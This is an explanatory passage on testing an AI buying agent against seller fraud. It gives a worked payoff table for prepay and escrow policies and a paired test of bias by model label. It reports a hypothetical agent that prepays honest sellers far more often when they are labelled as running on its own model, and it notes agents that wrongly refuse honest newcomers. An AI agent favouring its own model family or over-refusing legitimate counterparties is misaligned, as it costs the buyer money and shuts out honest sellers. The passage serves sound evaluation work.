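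The sellers in the test should include cheats who falsely claim a respectable origin, because a policy of favouring respectable origins gives sellers a reason to lie about theirs. The test should also include honest newcomers, since an agent can avoid almost every fraud by refusing everyone it doesn't recognise. Anthropic found that agents can fail both by believing a liar and by ignoring a lone colleague who has the decisive fact, and warned that making agents more suspicious in general fixes the first problem but worsens the second. The tester therefore has to count wrongful refusals separately from losses.

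Suppose a test uses 100 invented sellers of a $1,000 lens that is worth $1,200 to the buyer:

- 50 are honest and have a valid credential from a known company.
- 30 are honest newcomers with no credential.
- 10 are cheats who name nobody.
- 10 are cheats who claim to act for a known company, one of them with a stolen key that passes every check.

Escrow costs the buyer $30 per deal, and 10 of the newcomers turn it down because they need the money first. The cheats without a valid credential accept escrow and never ship anything.

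| Policy | Honest sellers lost, out of 80 | Cheats who keep the buyer's $1,000, out of 20 | Buyer's total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepay everyone | 0 | 20 | −$4,000 |
| Prepay anyone who names a known company | 30 | 10 | $0 |
| Prepay only with a valid credential, refuse the rest | 30 | 1 | $9,000 |
| Prepay with a valid credential, offer escrow to the rest | 10 | 1 | $11,830 |

A single accuracy score would be misleading. Prepaying everyone is the right decision for 80 of the 100 sellers but loses $4,000, while the third policy is right for only 69 but gains $9,000. The buyer's total also leaves out what the 30 rejected newcomers lose. They already have to accept worse terms while they build a record, and the third policy gives them no chance to start one.

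The last policy looks good, but the buyer's agent might still apply it unevenly. To check, the tester shows the agent each of the 50 honest, credentialed sellers twice, labeled once as running on the agent's own model and once as running on a rival's. Suppose the agent prepays 48 sellers under its own model's label and 38 under the rival's. Of the 50, it prepays 37 under both labels, 11 only under its own model's, 1 only under the rival's, and 1 under neither.

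The comparison depends on the 12 sellers whose treatment changed. If the name made no difference, they should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The agent is wrongly refusing ten more honest sellers under the rival's name, which costs the buyer $2,000 and gives it no added protection. The simplest remedy is to remove the model's name from what the agent sees and run the test again. The buyer should also repeat the test whenever the agent's model changes, since Chen found large differences even between models from the same developer.
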